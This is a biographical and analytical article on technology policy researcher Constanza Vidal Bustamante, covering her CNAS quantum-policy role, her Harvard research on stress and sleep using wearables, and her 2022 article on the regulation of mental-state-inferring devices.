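# Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante: from psychology research at Harvard to technology policy at CNAS

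## Her post at CNAS and how she reached it

Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante is a technology policy researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. She is a fellow in its Technology and National Security Program and leads the center's research on quantum technology, meaning computers, sensors and communication links that use the quantum states of atoms or light. She is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. She studied psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Harvard, where she completed her doctorate in 2024.

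The latest dated description of her post is the author biography in Vidal Bustamante and Peirce (2026), *The Entanglement Edge*, a CNAS report of May 2026 on quantum networks. There is no sign that she has changed post since. According to that biography, her work currently concerns the supply chains, factories and infrastructure that the United States needs to stay competitive in quantum technology. In an older, undated biography on her CNAS staff page, *Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante*, the emphasis is on protecting technology rather than manufacturing it. She was then mainly studying whether US efforts to keep foreign adversaries away from technologies such as quantum computers were effective. She also wanted to rethink the country's technology controls and its approach to research security, the protection of scientific work from theft or misuse by foreign states.

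### From Harvard to Washington

Her CV, Vidal Bustamante (2023), is the fullest account of her academic years. She entered Harvard in 2012 and graduated in 2016 with a bachelor's degree in psychology (cognitive neuroscience track), highest honors in the subject, and the department's faculty prize.

She began her doctorate three years later. Her CV lists no job in between, but her publications show whom she was working with. She co-wrote a 2019 paper on the development of the prefrontal cortex and was joint first author of a 2020 paper on how children, adolescents and young adults regulate their emotions. The Harvard psychologist Leah Somerville was the last author on both. In 2019 she also presented early data from the Human Connectome Project in Development, a brain-imaging project, and gave a talk on how to run brain scans with children and adolescents. On her personal site in 2024, she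 said she had more than eight years of experience leading research projects and analysis, which goes back to about the time of her first degree.

She started the doctorate in 2019 with Somerville and the neuroscientist Randy Buckner as advisers, and used phones and wearable sensors to track people's stress, sleep and mood in daily life. Her August 2023 CV gives May 2024 as the expected date of the degree, and Harvard University's *Doctoral Alumni in Psychology* lists her in the class of 2024. CNAS also credits her with a master's degree from Harvard but gives no date. During the doctorate, she taught introductory statistics to psychology students in 2021 and 2022, won two Harvard teaching awards, and advised undergraduates on the statistics in their honors theses.

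Vidal Bustamante began moving into policy while she was still at Harvard. In 2022 she became president of the Harvard Science Policy Group, which holds events on policy questions and helps young scientists who are considering policy careers. She also worked as a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, writing on digital technology and US technology strategy. In 2024 she held a Mirzayan fellowship, a science and technology policy fellowship at the US National Academies for graduate students and recent graduates, working mainly on the semiconductor workforce. The fellowship overlapped with her Belfer Center post. *About me* (Vidal Bustamante, 2024), the text of her personal site, describes both in the present tense.

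She joined CNAS in 2024, after her doctorate and no later than October. None of her published biographies gives the date, but when she wrote the text for her personal site, she had the doctorate and did not yet mention CNAS. By October 25, 2024, she was signing comments as a CNAS fellow in *Noteworthy* (2024), a series in which the center's staff annotate government documents. Her Georgetown appointment has no public starting date either. It appears in both of her 2026 biographies but not on the older staff page, so it probably came after the move to CNAS.

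### What CNAS is and what a fellow does there

CNAS calls itself independent and bipartisan. Its Technology and National Security Program focuses on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum technology, and also studies US technology partnerships abroad. Vivek Chilukuri directs the program and Janet Egan is his deputy. Both are senior fellows, one rank above Vidal Bustamante. Associate fellows, research associates and research assistants rank below her. The groups working on each technology are small. The CNAS page *quantum information sciences* lists four people on the quantum team: Vidal Bustamante, the associate fellow Sam Howell, the research assistant Morgan Peirce (who has since left) and an outside adjunct, Bob Sorensen.

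A fellow's main product is the long report. Both of Vidal Bustamante's 2026 reports, which she wrote with co-authors, drew on roundtables at CNAS and on interviews, in which dozens of experts from government, industry and universities took part. Several people commented on drafts, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, supported the work. Co-authors can bring in expertise that a psychologist lacks. John Burke, her co-author on the March report, *Quantum’s Industrial Moment* (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026), has a doctorate in atomic physics and formerly directed quantum science at the US Department of Defense. He is now chief product officer of Beacon Photonics, a start-up developing optical components for uses that include quantum technology. He therefore has a commercial interest in the field, and his biography in the report discloses the job.

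Much of her other work is explaining and commenting in public. In September 2025 she discussed quantum policy with Yuval Boger on the Superposition Guy's Podcast (CNAS, *Constanza Bustamante, Research Fellow at the Center for a New American Security*, 2025). In April 2026 she went on ChinaTalk to talk about the report with Burke (CNAS, *Quantum 201*, 2026).

The October 2024 comments are an example of her quicker work, and they show how far her brief extended beyond quantum technology in her first months. She commented on the passages about workers, visas and government purchasing in President Biden's national security memorandum on artificial intelligence. The memorandum made bringing in skilled foreigners a national security priority and mentioned training Americans only in passing. Vidal Bustamante read this as a sign of urgency, since a domestic workforce takes years to build, but she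 expected the lopsided emphasis to draw opposition from both parties. She saw a particular conflict in semiconductors. The administration had promoted the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes US chip manufacturing, as a source of good jobs for Americans, and now it wanted foreign experts in the same industry quickly. She asked whether it would reserve for US workers the jobs that need no advanced degree.

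She then criticized the memorandum for leaving terms undefined. It called for "appropriate vetting" of the foreign experts but didn't specify whether officials would judge people by their ties to particular countries or to particular organizations, or whether the same checks would apply to company employees and university students. She thought these details also mattered outside AI, because they could set a pattern for research security in semiconductors and quantum technology. She advised that a promised study of the AI talent market cover several technologies at once and identify the skills they share, so that workers could change fields as hiring rises and falls.

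Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, took a different line on the same passage about foreign talent. He called the barriers to skilled immigration the country's biggest own goal in the AI competition and did not discuss the political cost of removing them. The two views are compatible but do not amount to a single CNAS position. CNAS reports carry a notice that the center takes no institutional positions and that the content reflects "the views of their authors alone", so Vidal Bustamante's recommendations on quantum policy are her own and her co-authors'. The program's stated purpose is to secure America's edge in emerging technologies. Its fellows may differ on how the United States should keep its lead, but they share the premise in the program's work that it should try.

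### Is she a biotechnology fellow?

According to CNAS's staff page, Vidal Bustamante leads the quantum portfolio and "contributes to biotechnology policy work". That text seems to date from her early period at the center, since the recent publications below it include the AI memorandum comments of October 2024. People sometimes take her for a biotechnology specialist, with some basis, since her personal site in 2024 listed biotechnology, semiconductors and AI among the technologies she was investigating.

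Later descriptions don't mention biotechnology. The online journal Just Security, in an undated biography titled *Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante*, describes her as leading research on quantum and space technology policy. The biographies in the March and May 2026 reports mention only quantum policy. The order of the undated texts is partly a guess, but CNAS never describes her as leading its biotechnology work. Most likely, biotechnology was a side duty when she arrived, and it ended or became too small to mention as the quantum portfolio grew.

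The bylines support this too. Chilukuri and Hannah Kelley wrote CNAS's main report on the subject, *Biopower* (January 2025). The title refers to a nation's capacity to use new biotechnologies for economic and security purposes. Chilukuri and Kelley argue that the United States still holds the strongest position but could lose it to China. They call for at least $20 billion in new federal funding, a national biobank, and a single federal office through which companies could deal with biotechnology regulation. Chilukuri is also executive director of the biotechnology task force that CNAS set up under Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security.

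Others at the center have written on narrower questions. Sam Howell argues in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (War on the Rocks, 2026) for a federally led effort to make biological data usable by AI systems. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote about AI and the risk of biological weapons, and Carol Kuntz about the weaknesses of life science databases in the United States. Vidal Bustamante's name is on none of these, but a byline does not record everyone who helped, and people in a program this small work on more than one subject. Howell, for example, is also on the quantum team. "Contributes" may well have been accurate, for instance if Vidal Bustamante commented on drafts or helped to run meetings, but it does not make biotechnology her field.

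Her doctorate may add to the confusion, since research with wearable sensors and health data can sound like biotechnology. Chilukuri and Kelley define biotechnology as technology, such as gene editing, that manipulates biology to create products and services. Her doctoral work does not fit that definition because she measured how people slept, moved and felt, and did not engineer anything biological.

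She did join one public expert panel that covered biotechnology, along with AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The panel, held on November 13, 2025, was about technology competition between the United States and China. CNAS announced it as *U.S.-China Technology Competition* (2025) and directed viewers to the American Leadership Initiative. CNAS published no account of her remarks with the announcement and no transcript has surfaced, so it is unknown whether she discussed AI or biotechnology, or what she said about them. Because the panel also covered her own portfolio, her presence is not evidence that she spoke as a biotechnology expert.

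She appears to have published nothing on AI combined with biology. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), which CNAS sent to the Trump administration in March 2025, includes a section on the subject, with proposals such as tighter screening by companies that make DNA to order. She is not one of its eight authors. In her October 2024 comments, she made only one minor remark touching on both fields. The memorandum told agencies to meet and explore ways of speeding up visa processing for people working with "sensitive technologies", and she observed that the undefined term might cover biotechnology as well as quantum and clean energy. Among her longer publications, the closest to the subject is a 2022 article, from her time as a doctoral student, on machines that try to infer people's mental states from biometric signals.

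## Doctoral research on stress, sleep and mood

Vidal Bustamante's doctoral research examined whether people feel worse or sleep differently when their stress rises above its usual level. Psychologists call this within-person change. Studying it requires many measurements of the same people, so she used deep phenotyping, the intensive tracking of individuals over months with phones, wearable sensors and frequent questionnaires.

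Comparing people with each other cannot answer the question. In this invented example, three students rate their stress from 1 to 5 and record their average sleep for a calm week and a tense week.

| Student (invented) | Calm week | Tense week |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | stress 1, sleep 6.5 hours | stress 2, sleep 6 hours |
| Beth | stress 2, sleep 7.5 hours | stress 3, sleep 7 hours |
| Carla | stress 3, sleep 8.5 hours | stress 4, sleep 8 hours |

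Carla is the most stressed of the three and sleeps the longest. Across the students, each extra point of average stress goes with an extra hour of sleep. But each student sleeps half an hour less when her own stress rises by a point. Comparing the students is misleading because they differ in other ways. Carla, for example, may need more sleep. To remove such differences, a researcher subtracts each student's own average from her scores and checks whether the remaining changes in stress and sleep are related.

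Her earlier laboratory work mostly examined differences between age groups. According to her Buckner Lab profile, she was research manager for the Human Connectome Project in Development in Somerville's laboratory between her two periods of study at Harvard. The project charts how brain networks change with age in children, adolescents and adults. Her 2020 paper on emotion regulation covers reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently so that it hurts less, and linguistic distancing, which means describing it in more detached words.

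### Stressful months and irregular sleep

Her first major within-person study followed 30 girls aged 15 to 17 in Seattle for a year. *Within-person fluctuations in stressful life events, sleep, and anxiety and depression symptoms* (Vidal Bustamante, Rodman and colleagues, 2020) examined whether disturbed sleep helps to explain why stressful events lead to anxiety and depression. The team recruited the girls between 2016 and 2018, before she started her doctorate. It limited the sample to one sex and a narrow age range to keep differences between participants small, and chose girls of this age because they are at higher risk of stress-related symptoms. Sixty percent of them had met the criteria for an anxiety or depressive disorder at some point.

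Each girl came to the laboratory once a month. Staff interviewed her about the past month's events and rated how severe each would be for someone of her age and sex, so the stress score did not depend only on how upset she felt. She also filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety (scored from 0 to 21) and depression (0 to 27) over the previous two weeks. The girls attended 355 of the 360 planned visits. They wore a commercial wristband all year, which gave 6,824 days of sleep data.

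In months when a girl had more stress than usual for her, she was also more anxious, by 0.15 points for each extra point of stress (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). Depression rose a month later, by 0.13 points (0.03 to 0.23). These effects are small, since a rise in stress of one standard deviation (3.3 points) corresponds to about half a point on the anxiety scale.

The girls did not sleep noticeably less in stressful months, but the length of their sleep varied more from night to night. For each extra point of stress, the standard deviation of their sleep length grew by about two minutes, both in the same month and in the two weeks after the visit. When the standard deviation was an hour above a girl's usual level, her anxiety score was about half a point higher.

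The researchers then combined these links and estimated that irregular sleep accounted for 28% of the relationship between stress and anxiety. The interval runs from 0.2% to 83%, so irregular sleep could account for almost none of the relationship or most of it. It is also uncertain whether irregular sleep came before anxiety, because the measures of both cover the same two weeks. Variation in sleep length did not clearly predict anxiety in the following period. But when a girl kept close to her usual sleeping hours on some days and strayed far from them on others, her anxiety and depression scores were higher in the following period. Anxiety did not clearly predict later sleep.

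The paper contains 44 estimates of this kind, and about two would pass the 95% threshold by chance even if no real relationships existed. At least nine clearly pass it, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it may explain individual results. Two of the nine contradict the hypothesis. Once the model allowed for how much the regularity of a girl's bedtimes and waking times varied, her depression score was slightly higher when those times were closer to her average than usual.

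Vidal Bustamante suggested, based on the study, that later school start times might give teenagers longer and more consistent sleep and so reduce some of the risk. She made the suggestion in *Would delaying the school day prevent anxiety in adolescents?*, a feature from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, which owns the journal. The idea is plausible, but the study did not involve changing any school's hours.

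### From wrist movement to hours of sleep

The wristbands in the Seattle study used their manufacturers' private formulas to decide when a girl was asleep. For their work with college students, the Harvard researchers wrote their own software, DPSleep, and released the code. Rahimi-Eichi, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Open-source Longitudinal Sleep Analysis From Accelerometer Data (DPSleep)*, explain how it works, and Vidal Bustamante is the third author. The raw material is the acceleration of the wrist in three directions, which the band records 30 times a second in students. The software turns it into an estimate of one main sleep period per day:

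1. It removes the time when the band was off the wrist. A sleeping arm still moves a little, whereas a band lying on a table produces an almost flat signal.
2. For each remaining minute, it calculates the strength of the movement signal and ranks it against that person's other minutes. "Low activity" therefore means low for that person.
3. It gives minutes in the person's quietest quarter a score of 1 and minutes in the more active half a negative score. It then slides a 100-minute window along the scores to find the main block of sleep and a 60-minute window to locate its start and end. It also joins blocks less than 22.5 minutes apart.
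4. It adjusts the edges to take in neighboring quiet minutes. Here it also uses a button on the band, which participants press when they start trying to sleep and when they wake.

Two people then check the result and correct it by hand. In 1,448 nights from six students, they changed 18% of the estimates, and 9% by more than an hour. The correction matters for the later studies because Vidal Bustamante was looking for sleep differences far smaller than an hour.

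The researchers checked the corrected estimates against two independent records, phone use and the students' own sleep ratings. The phones generally lay unused during the estimated sleep periods, and all six students rated their shorter nights as worse. Both checks support the method, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison with polysomnography, the standard laboratory measure of sleep, which records brain activity and other body signals. Software and human checkers can also misinterpret movement. One morning, a student seems to have got up early and taken a bus or train, and both misjudged when the sleep ended, an error revealed by phone and location data. The method also works better for people who sleep in one long block than for people who take many short naps.

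Other researchers have since adapted DPSleep. *Age- and sex-related differences in sleep patterns* (2025) applies a fully automated version to recordings of up to eight days from UK Biobank, a large British health database. *Clinical Implementation of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Activity Reporting for Inpatient Psychiatric Monitoring* (2026) uses the software to produce sleep reports on psychiatric inpatients.

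### Academic and social stress in the first year of college

The college study covered more of daily life than the Seattle one and measured it every day. *Fluctuations in behavior and affect in college students measured using deep phenotyping* (Vidal Bustamante, Coombs and colleagues, 2022) followed 49 first-year students through a full academic year. Vidal Bustamante and Garth Coombs contributed equally to the paper. The students were in their third year when the pandemic closed the campus in March 2020, so the first-year data date from about 2017–18, again before her doctorate.

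Every night the students answered 46 questions on their phones about their mood, stress, sleep, studying and social life. They wore the wristband continuously and visited the laboratory every three to four weeks. Three times in the year they completed a 90-item questionnaire on psychological symptoms. The researchers paid them a dollar for each survey and another for each day with the wristband, plus bonuses for staying in the study. Even so, the researchers dropped 19 of the 68 enrolled students, mostly because they withdrew early or completed fewer than 100 surveys.

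The average student's stress followed the academic calendar. It was high in the first weeks and around exams, lower at weekends and lowest in the winter break, when students also slept longer. The average student reported academic stress, the most common kind, on 67% of days and social stress (involving friends, family, roommates or partners) on 32%. Unlike social stress, academic stress almost disappeared in the holidays.

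The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the students into three groups based on their averages on 15 measures. Twelve students had little stress of any kind. Seventeen had frequent academic stress but little social stress, and they earned the highest grades. The remaining 20 had both kinds, along with the worst mood and the most psychological symptoms. Another model classified each day as low, medium or high distress. It placed this last group in high distress for most of both semesters and never in low distress, even during the winter break.

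Because of this contrast, the researchers tested the two kinds of stress against each other. Students who reported social stress more often during a semester had more symptoms at its end, even after the researchers adjusted for academic stress and symptoms at the start of the year. Reporting social stress every day rather than never corresponded to a symptom score 9.6 points higher (standard error 3.3). Students averaged about 45 on this scale, and scores above 63 count as clinical. The estimate for academic stress was −4.2 points (standard error 4.0), which is indistinguishable from zero.

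The finding is useful for identifying students who may need help, but most of it comes from comparing students with one another. It does not establish that a given student gets worse when her social stress rises, just as Carla's long nights do not show that stress lengthens sleep. Students who are already distressed may also see more conflict in their relationships, or cause more of it. The researchers ran the test only after seeing the groups, and they used the same data. Because stress and negative mood were among the 15 measures that defined the groups, the most stressed group could be expected to have the most symptoms.

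The pandemic provided a better test of whether the groups reflect lasting differences. In spring 2020, 43 of the 49 students joined a 13-week follow-up with phone surveys and questionnaires but no wristbands. The group that had been most distressed in the first year again had the highest anxiety and depression scores, and its social stress stayed high into the summer, after exams had ended. This supports the idea that the differences last, but it doesn't show that the result holds for other people, since these were the same students from one elite university.

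The paper needed two corrections, neither of which affects these findings. *Publisher Correction* (Vidal Bustamante, Coombs and colleagues, 2022) replaced wrong figures for the mean and median number of surveys per student. *Author Correction* (Vidal Bustamante, Coombs and colleagues, 2022) dealt with competing interests. One co-author, Jukka-Pekka Onnela, co-founded Beiwe, a digital phenotyping company with the same name as the study's survey app.

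### The dissertation and a separate model for each student

In her online summary of her dissertation research, *Harnessing digital technology to uncover the dynamic effects of stress*, Vidal Bustamante describes her subject as the effect of real-world stressors on emotions, sleep and social behavior, and the longer-term consequences for health. Neither the summary nor her 2023 CV, which she wrote before finishing the dissertation, gives its title. The closest substitute may be the title of the talks and posters she lists for 2022 and 2023, "Continuous Examination of Real-World Stress and Response Using Deep, Dynamic Phenotyping."

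The best guide to its findings is probably a paper that she was preparing in August 2023 and published the next year, again as joint first author with Coombs. It comes closest to the question behind the whole project. Earlier studies disagreed on whether stress shortens the following night's sleep, short sleep raises the next day's stress, or both. Vidal Bustamante, Coombs and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Assessment of Real-World Associations Between Stress and Sleep Duration*, suspected that the answer differs from person to person and that group averages hide this. They went back to the same 49 students and fitted a separate model to each one's data, with a median of 178 usable days per student:

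sleep(t) = β₀ + β₁ × stress(t − 1) + β₂ × weekday(t) + error(t)

Here sleep(t) is the minutes slept in the night leading into day t, and stress(t − 1) is the rating the student gave the evening before. The weekday term accounts for the weekly timetable. The main coefficient, β₁, is the change in minutes of sleep for each extra point of stress on a five-point scale. To test the opposite order, with sleep before stress, the researchers replaced stress(t − 1) with stress(t), the rating for the day after that night.

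In 45 of the 49 students, more stress went with less sleep in at least one of the two tests, but a link between stress and sleep was statistically clear in only 19 of the 49. The researchers reported that stress preceded shorter sleep in eight of these students, short sleep preceded stress in five, and both patterns appeared in six. One of the five was misclassified, because this student slept longer before stressful days. A faulty wristband had also lost the student's sleep data for the whole spring semester. Each extra point of stress typically went with 17 fewer minutes of sleep that night in students whose stress clearly preceded shorter sleep, and with 18 fewer minutes the night before in those whose short sleep clearly preceded stress.

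The categories are also less distinct than they look from the counts. One student in the stress-first category slept 17 minutes less after each extra point of stress and 13 minutes less before it, but only the first figure passed the threshold. Other cases are more convincing, such as a student who slept 33 minutes less after an extra point of stress and only 4 minutes less before one. Some students probably differ in whether stress or short sleep comes first, but the data are too noisy to sort all 19 reliably.

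A single group model of all the students pulled the individual estimates toward the average and even reversed the direction of some. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues treat this as a distortion and a reason to model people separately. Their argument is strong when people truly differ. But the pull toward the average also tempers estimates that are extreme only by chance, which is an advantage for students with little data, some of whom had only 84 usable days.

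These studies were all observational, so none can establish cause. Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations based on stable differences, such as a student's background or usual need for sleep. Measuring stress before sleep, or sleep before stress, gives some evidence about which came first. But neither method rules out other causes that change from day to day. As the 2024 paper acknowledges, a student may stay up late to prepare for an exam and then feel stressed while taking it, in which case the exam explains both. An experiment could test whether sleep itself affects stress, for example by randomly assigning some students to a regular sleep schedule.

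Later work has not settled the matter. *The moderating role of conscientiousness in the temporal association of stress* (2024) found no two-way link over time between stress and sleep in students. One possible reason is that its participants rated their stress the next morning, when sleep may have made them remember it as milder, while the Harvard students rated theirs in the evening. Researchers have also continued to separate change within people from differences between them. In *Toward an idiographic understanding of the role of sleep‐mood dynamics*, Drexl, Ranjbar and colleagues (2025) studied 113 Swiss adolescents to see how much the link between sleep and next-day mood varies between individuals, and whether that variation is related to anxiety and depression. *Low-Burden Digital Phenotyping of Affective Risk* (2026) makes the same separation in 120 US students, using phone surveys,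 voice recordings and behavioral data, and links sleep, speech rate and positive emoji use to mental health.

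## First policy work: machines that infer mental states, and technology strategy

Vidal Bustamante's main policy article from her student years is about the kinds of devices she used in her doctoral research. A wristband that records a volunteer's sleep for a study can also give its owner a daily stress score, and some employers and schools have put sensors on their workers and students. *Should machines be allowed to 'read our minds'?* (Vidal Bustamante, Alama-Maruta and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such techniques work and how the law should treat them. It appeared in the MIT Science Policy Review that August and contains no new data. Vidal Bustamante was the first of four authors, from Harvard, Warsaw and Munich.

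### From a bodily signal to a mental state

Older biometric techniques, such as fingerprinting, identify people. The article covers newer ones that are said to detect what someone feels, wants or intends. A sensor records a signal, software reduces it to a few measurements, and a formula or trained model turns those into a label such as "stressed".

| Signal | Measurements | What the label describes | Example |
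|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat and heartbeat | Electrical properties of the skin, heart rate | Stress | Fitbit wristbands, which add exercise and sleep data to give a daily score |
| Voice | Pitch, pace, volume, pauses | Emotional tone, such as "annoyed" or "curious" | Amazon's Halo wristband |
| Brain activity | Voltages at the forehead and behind the ears | Focus, relaxation | The Muse headband, which plays weather sounds in response |
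| Face | Expressions on camera | Emotion, attention, fitness for a job | Classroom cameras in China, hiring software |
| Phone and wristband data | Location, movement, calls, sleep length | Social avoidance, insomnia | Psychiatric research |

The psychiatric research in the last row is close to Vidal Bustamante's own, and the article treats it more favorably than the rest. Participants give informed consent under the supervision of an ethics board. They usually report their own thoughts and moods, so researchers can look for physical patterns that accompany distress without having to infer the distress itself. She had a professional interest in keeping such research legal, though the authors declared no conflict of interest.

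### How accurate the techniques are

The last step, from measurement to label, is the weakest. A fast heartbeat can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. The article cites reviews by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, who found that people show the same emotion differently from one situation to the next. Emotions such as fear and anger also do not necessarily produce distinct patterns in the body. The AI Now Institute's *Biometric surveillance is quietly expanding* also concludes that the science does not justify selling many of these systems, but it cites the same review of facial expressions, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

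Companies can sell the products with little proof that they work. The makers of Cove, a device that vibrates behind the ears and supposedly calms the wearer, supported their claim with an in-house report that gave little detail on methods or statistics.

Even careful researchers have trouble with the measurements. In one study of people with schizophrenia, the amount of missing movement and location data was related to symptom severity, so the gaps could distort a result. Researchers have not agreed on how far a watch's heart rate reading may differ from a clinical instrument's. Jukka-Pekka Onnela, a co-author of Vidal Bustamante's college study, downloaded data from the same Apple Watch twice and got two different datasets, probably because Apple had changed its software in between. A researcher following a patient for a year could mistake such an update for a change in the patient. Emotion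 software also makes more errors with some groups than others, as some programs rate Black faces as more negative than white ones and some read young adults more accurately than old people.

Vidal Bustamante and colleagues rely on two studies to show the clinical promise of these methods. In one, departures from patients' usual phone behavior and self-reported mood signaled a higher risk of schizophrenia relapse. In the other, a pilot study, short surveys on the phones of psychiatric inpatients predicted suicide attempts in the month after discharge better than a traditional clinical assessment did. Both studies used self-reports, so neither is evidence that sensors alone can detect a mental state. The article supports the claim that the evidence is poor, but it gives no error rate for any product, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a given device is wrong.

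### The uses it worries about and the rules it proposes

The article's main concern is readings that other people use to make decisions. Border agencies have used facial expressions to guess travelers' intentions. Some Chinese schools had cameras that alerted teachers when students looked inattentive or unhappy, and some Chinese companies put sensors in workers' caps and office chairs. Employers in several countries, including the United States, have used software that scores job applicants on their voices and faces. In all these cases, people are judged by involuntary signals or by intentions they never acted on. These judgments can also last, for example if a teacher comes to expect less of a student the software keeps marking as distracted.

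Consumer devices carry risks too. Amazon has patented a way for its Alexa assistant to detect a user's mood or illness from their voice and choose music or advertisements to match. In 2021, a third-party health company exposed data on more than 61 million Fitbit and Apple Watch users.

Vidal Bustamante and her coauthors found that US law left most of this unregulated. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers data held by health care providers, insurers and their business partners, but not data held by fitness tracker makers. The Food and Drug Administration does not review "general wellness" products that make no medical claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company breaks its own privacy promises, but does not specify what those promises must be.

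Their other main complaint is that laws in Europe and the United States define biometric data by its use in identifying people. They conclude that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets no requirements for inferring mental states from behavior. That overstates the gap, because the GDPR's general rules cover any data about an identifiable person and its stricter rules cover health data. California's privacy law also counts inferences about a consumer's psychological trends as personal information. But these laws did lack rules specifically for machines that infer mental states.

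The article proposes that governments:

- widen the legal definition of biometric data to include signals used to infer mental states
- require companies to disclose their uses, evidence and risks, and to get people's consent in advance
- check products' claims before they go on sale and monitor them afterward
- give regulators the resources and fines to enforce the rules, and give those affected a way to complain and obtain remedies
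- coordinate their rules internationally.

These considerations are general, and the authors do not say how accurate a product must be. They also take no clear position on banning emotion detection altogether, though they report that scholars, campaign groups and European data protection authorities wanted a ban.

### Whether the problem needs new law

The legal scholar Francis Shen had already made a strong case against this kind of alarm in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* (2013). He warned that too much talk of *1984* and *Minority Report* could leave the debate "too untethered from scientific reality". He told readers "Don't panic!", because he argued that existing constitutional protections were good enough. Applied to the 2022 article, the objection is that a machine that cannot read minds cannot invade mental privacy, and that ordinary law against false claims can deal with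 products that don't work.

The article answers the first part well. People who know that a machine is constantly scrutinizing them may become guarded and anxious even if its readings are wrong, especially if they expect unfair treatment as a result. An applicant rejected because of a wrong reading still loses the job. The Hastings Center Report article *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* similarly argues that mental privacy may be at risk if the data do support inferences about the mind, or if someone makes decisions based on them.

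Shen was also writing about the government, which the US Constitution restrains far more than it does private employers and device makers. Existing law may not be enough for more accurate machines. *A Mental Trespass* (2021), a study of AI lie detection, found that US law already covered most of what the study calls truth metering but was ambiguous and inadequate for technologies that expose thoughts.

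But the objection reveals a weakness in the proposals. Checking claims before sale would keep out machines that don't work, but an accurate machine would pass and could be more invasive. Consent would then be the main protection, and it is a weak one when an employer asks for it. The article does not say which uses should be illegal even when the machine is accurate.

### How the law has changed

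The EU has since answered that question for some uses. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, however accurate the systems are, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so it covers many of the classroom, office and hiring uses that worried Vidal Bustamante and her co-authors.

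The 2022 article was written before the final Act, so it discussed the 2021 draft. It described real-time remote identification in public places as the only use the draft would ban, but the draft would also have banned some manipulative systems and social scoring by public authorities. The final Act's definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data identify a person, a change the article had recommended. Campaign groups had also called for this change, and there is no sign that the article influenced the law.

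Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires those who use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, except in some police work. It does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that only detects tired drivers is not emotion recognition under the Act. The 2022 article, however, counts fatigue as a mental state.

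Other legal changes have mostly concerned data from the nervous system. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* notes that Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data, but the 2022 article's legal review does not mention the amendment. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado's protection applies only to data used for identification, the same limit the 2022 article criticized. California's has no such limit but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it covers data from a headband that reads brain activity but not from software that reads faces.

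### A data agenda for adolescent mental health

Another 2022 publication, *Toward a Demand-Driven, Collaborative Data Agenda for Adolescent Mental Health* (Verhulst, Vidal Bustamante and colleagues), was about which research on teenagers governments and charities most need. The researchers searched the literature from 2010 to 2020 and sorted it into ten topics, including everyday stress, trauma and suicidal behavior. In June 2020, the Governance Lab, a research group in Brooklyn, and UNICEF held two online workshops where 54 experts discussed the list. In a survey afterward, more experts ranked promoting teenagers' mental health first than any other topic, and treatment and support came next.

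The authors call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that most of the experts came from Europe and the United States. Almost none of the experts came from government, although the agenda was partly meant for policymakers. The paper lists Vidal Bustamante at the Governance Lab, but her 2023 CV mentions no post there. The journal received the manuscript in September 2021, so she was probably doing policy-related work before she became president of the Harvard Science Policy Group in 2022. She was still president in February 2024.

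### The Mirzayan fellowship and the Belfer Center

For her 2024 Mirzayan fellowship, the National Academies placed her with their Board on Health Sciences Policy. She described her work there as helping to organize initiatives on innovation and workforce development in semiconductors, medicine and other strategic fields.

Her biography at Just Security says that at the National Academies and the Belfer Center she wrote reports on the semiconductor workforce, the governance of digital technology and US technology strategy. Only the strategy report has been matched to a publication with her name on it. The others may be unpublished or may have appeared without individual credit. Gluck, Sodhi and Higuchi wrote the Belfer Center's *Community Colleges and the Semiconductor Workforce* (June 2023), which is easy to mistake for her report on the semiconductor workforce.

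*Unraveling the Political Dynamics Shaping the U.S. Strategy for Technology Leadership*, a February 2024 working paper by Vidal Bustamante and Douglass Calidas, examines how the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 got through Congress and whether similar laws could follow. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Congressional staff from both parties shared their views with the pair.

They found that both parties wanted the United States to lead in technologies with military and commercial uses, mainly because of competition with China, but disagreed about three things:

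- **The purpose.** The original Senate proposal for the science part of the law listed technologies important for competing with other countries. House Democrats wanted research on problems such as climate change and inequality.
- **The means.** The first Trump administration relied on tariffs and restrictions on Chinese companies. The Biden administration kept up the pressure and added large investments at home.
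- **The stage of development.** Outside defense, the government had long paid mainly for basic research. Paying for factories met objections that officials would pick winners and waste money.

Vidal Bustamante and Calidas concluded that national security would keep the parties united on the general aim but might not settle these disputes. The law's funding supports their conclusion. Congress provided $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, but it only authorized spending on the science programs, and later budgets fell well short of the authorized amounts. Still, the paper is mostly about one law, which is a narrow basis for predicting what will happen to others.

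It also predicted that if Donald Trump returned to office, he might find industrial policy a promising area for cooperation with Democrats, provided he kept to security and growth and did not ask them to give up their commitments on labor and the environment. In March 2025, Trump instead urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act. That August, his administration converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Industrial policy survived, but through an executive branch deal that gave the government part ownership, which the paper had not listed among its ways to finance manufacturing.

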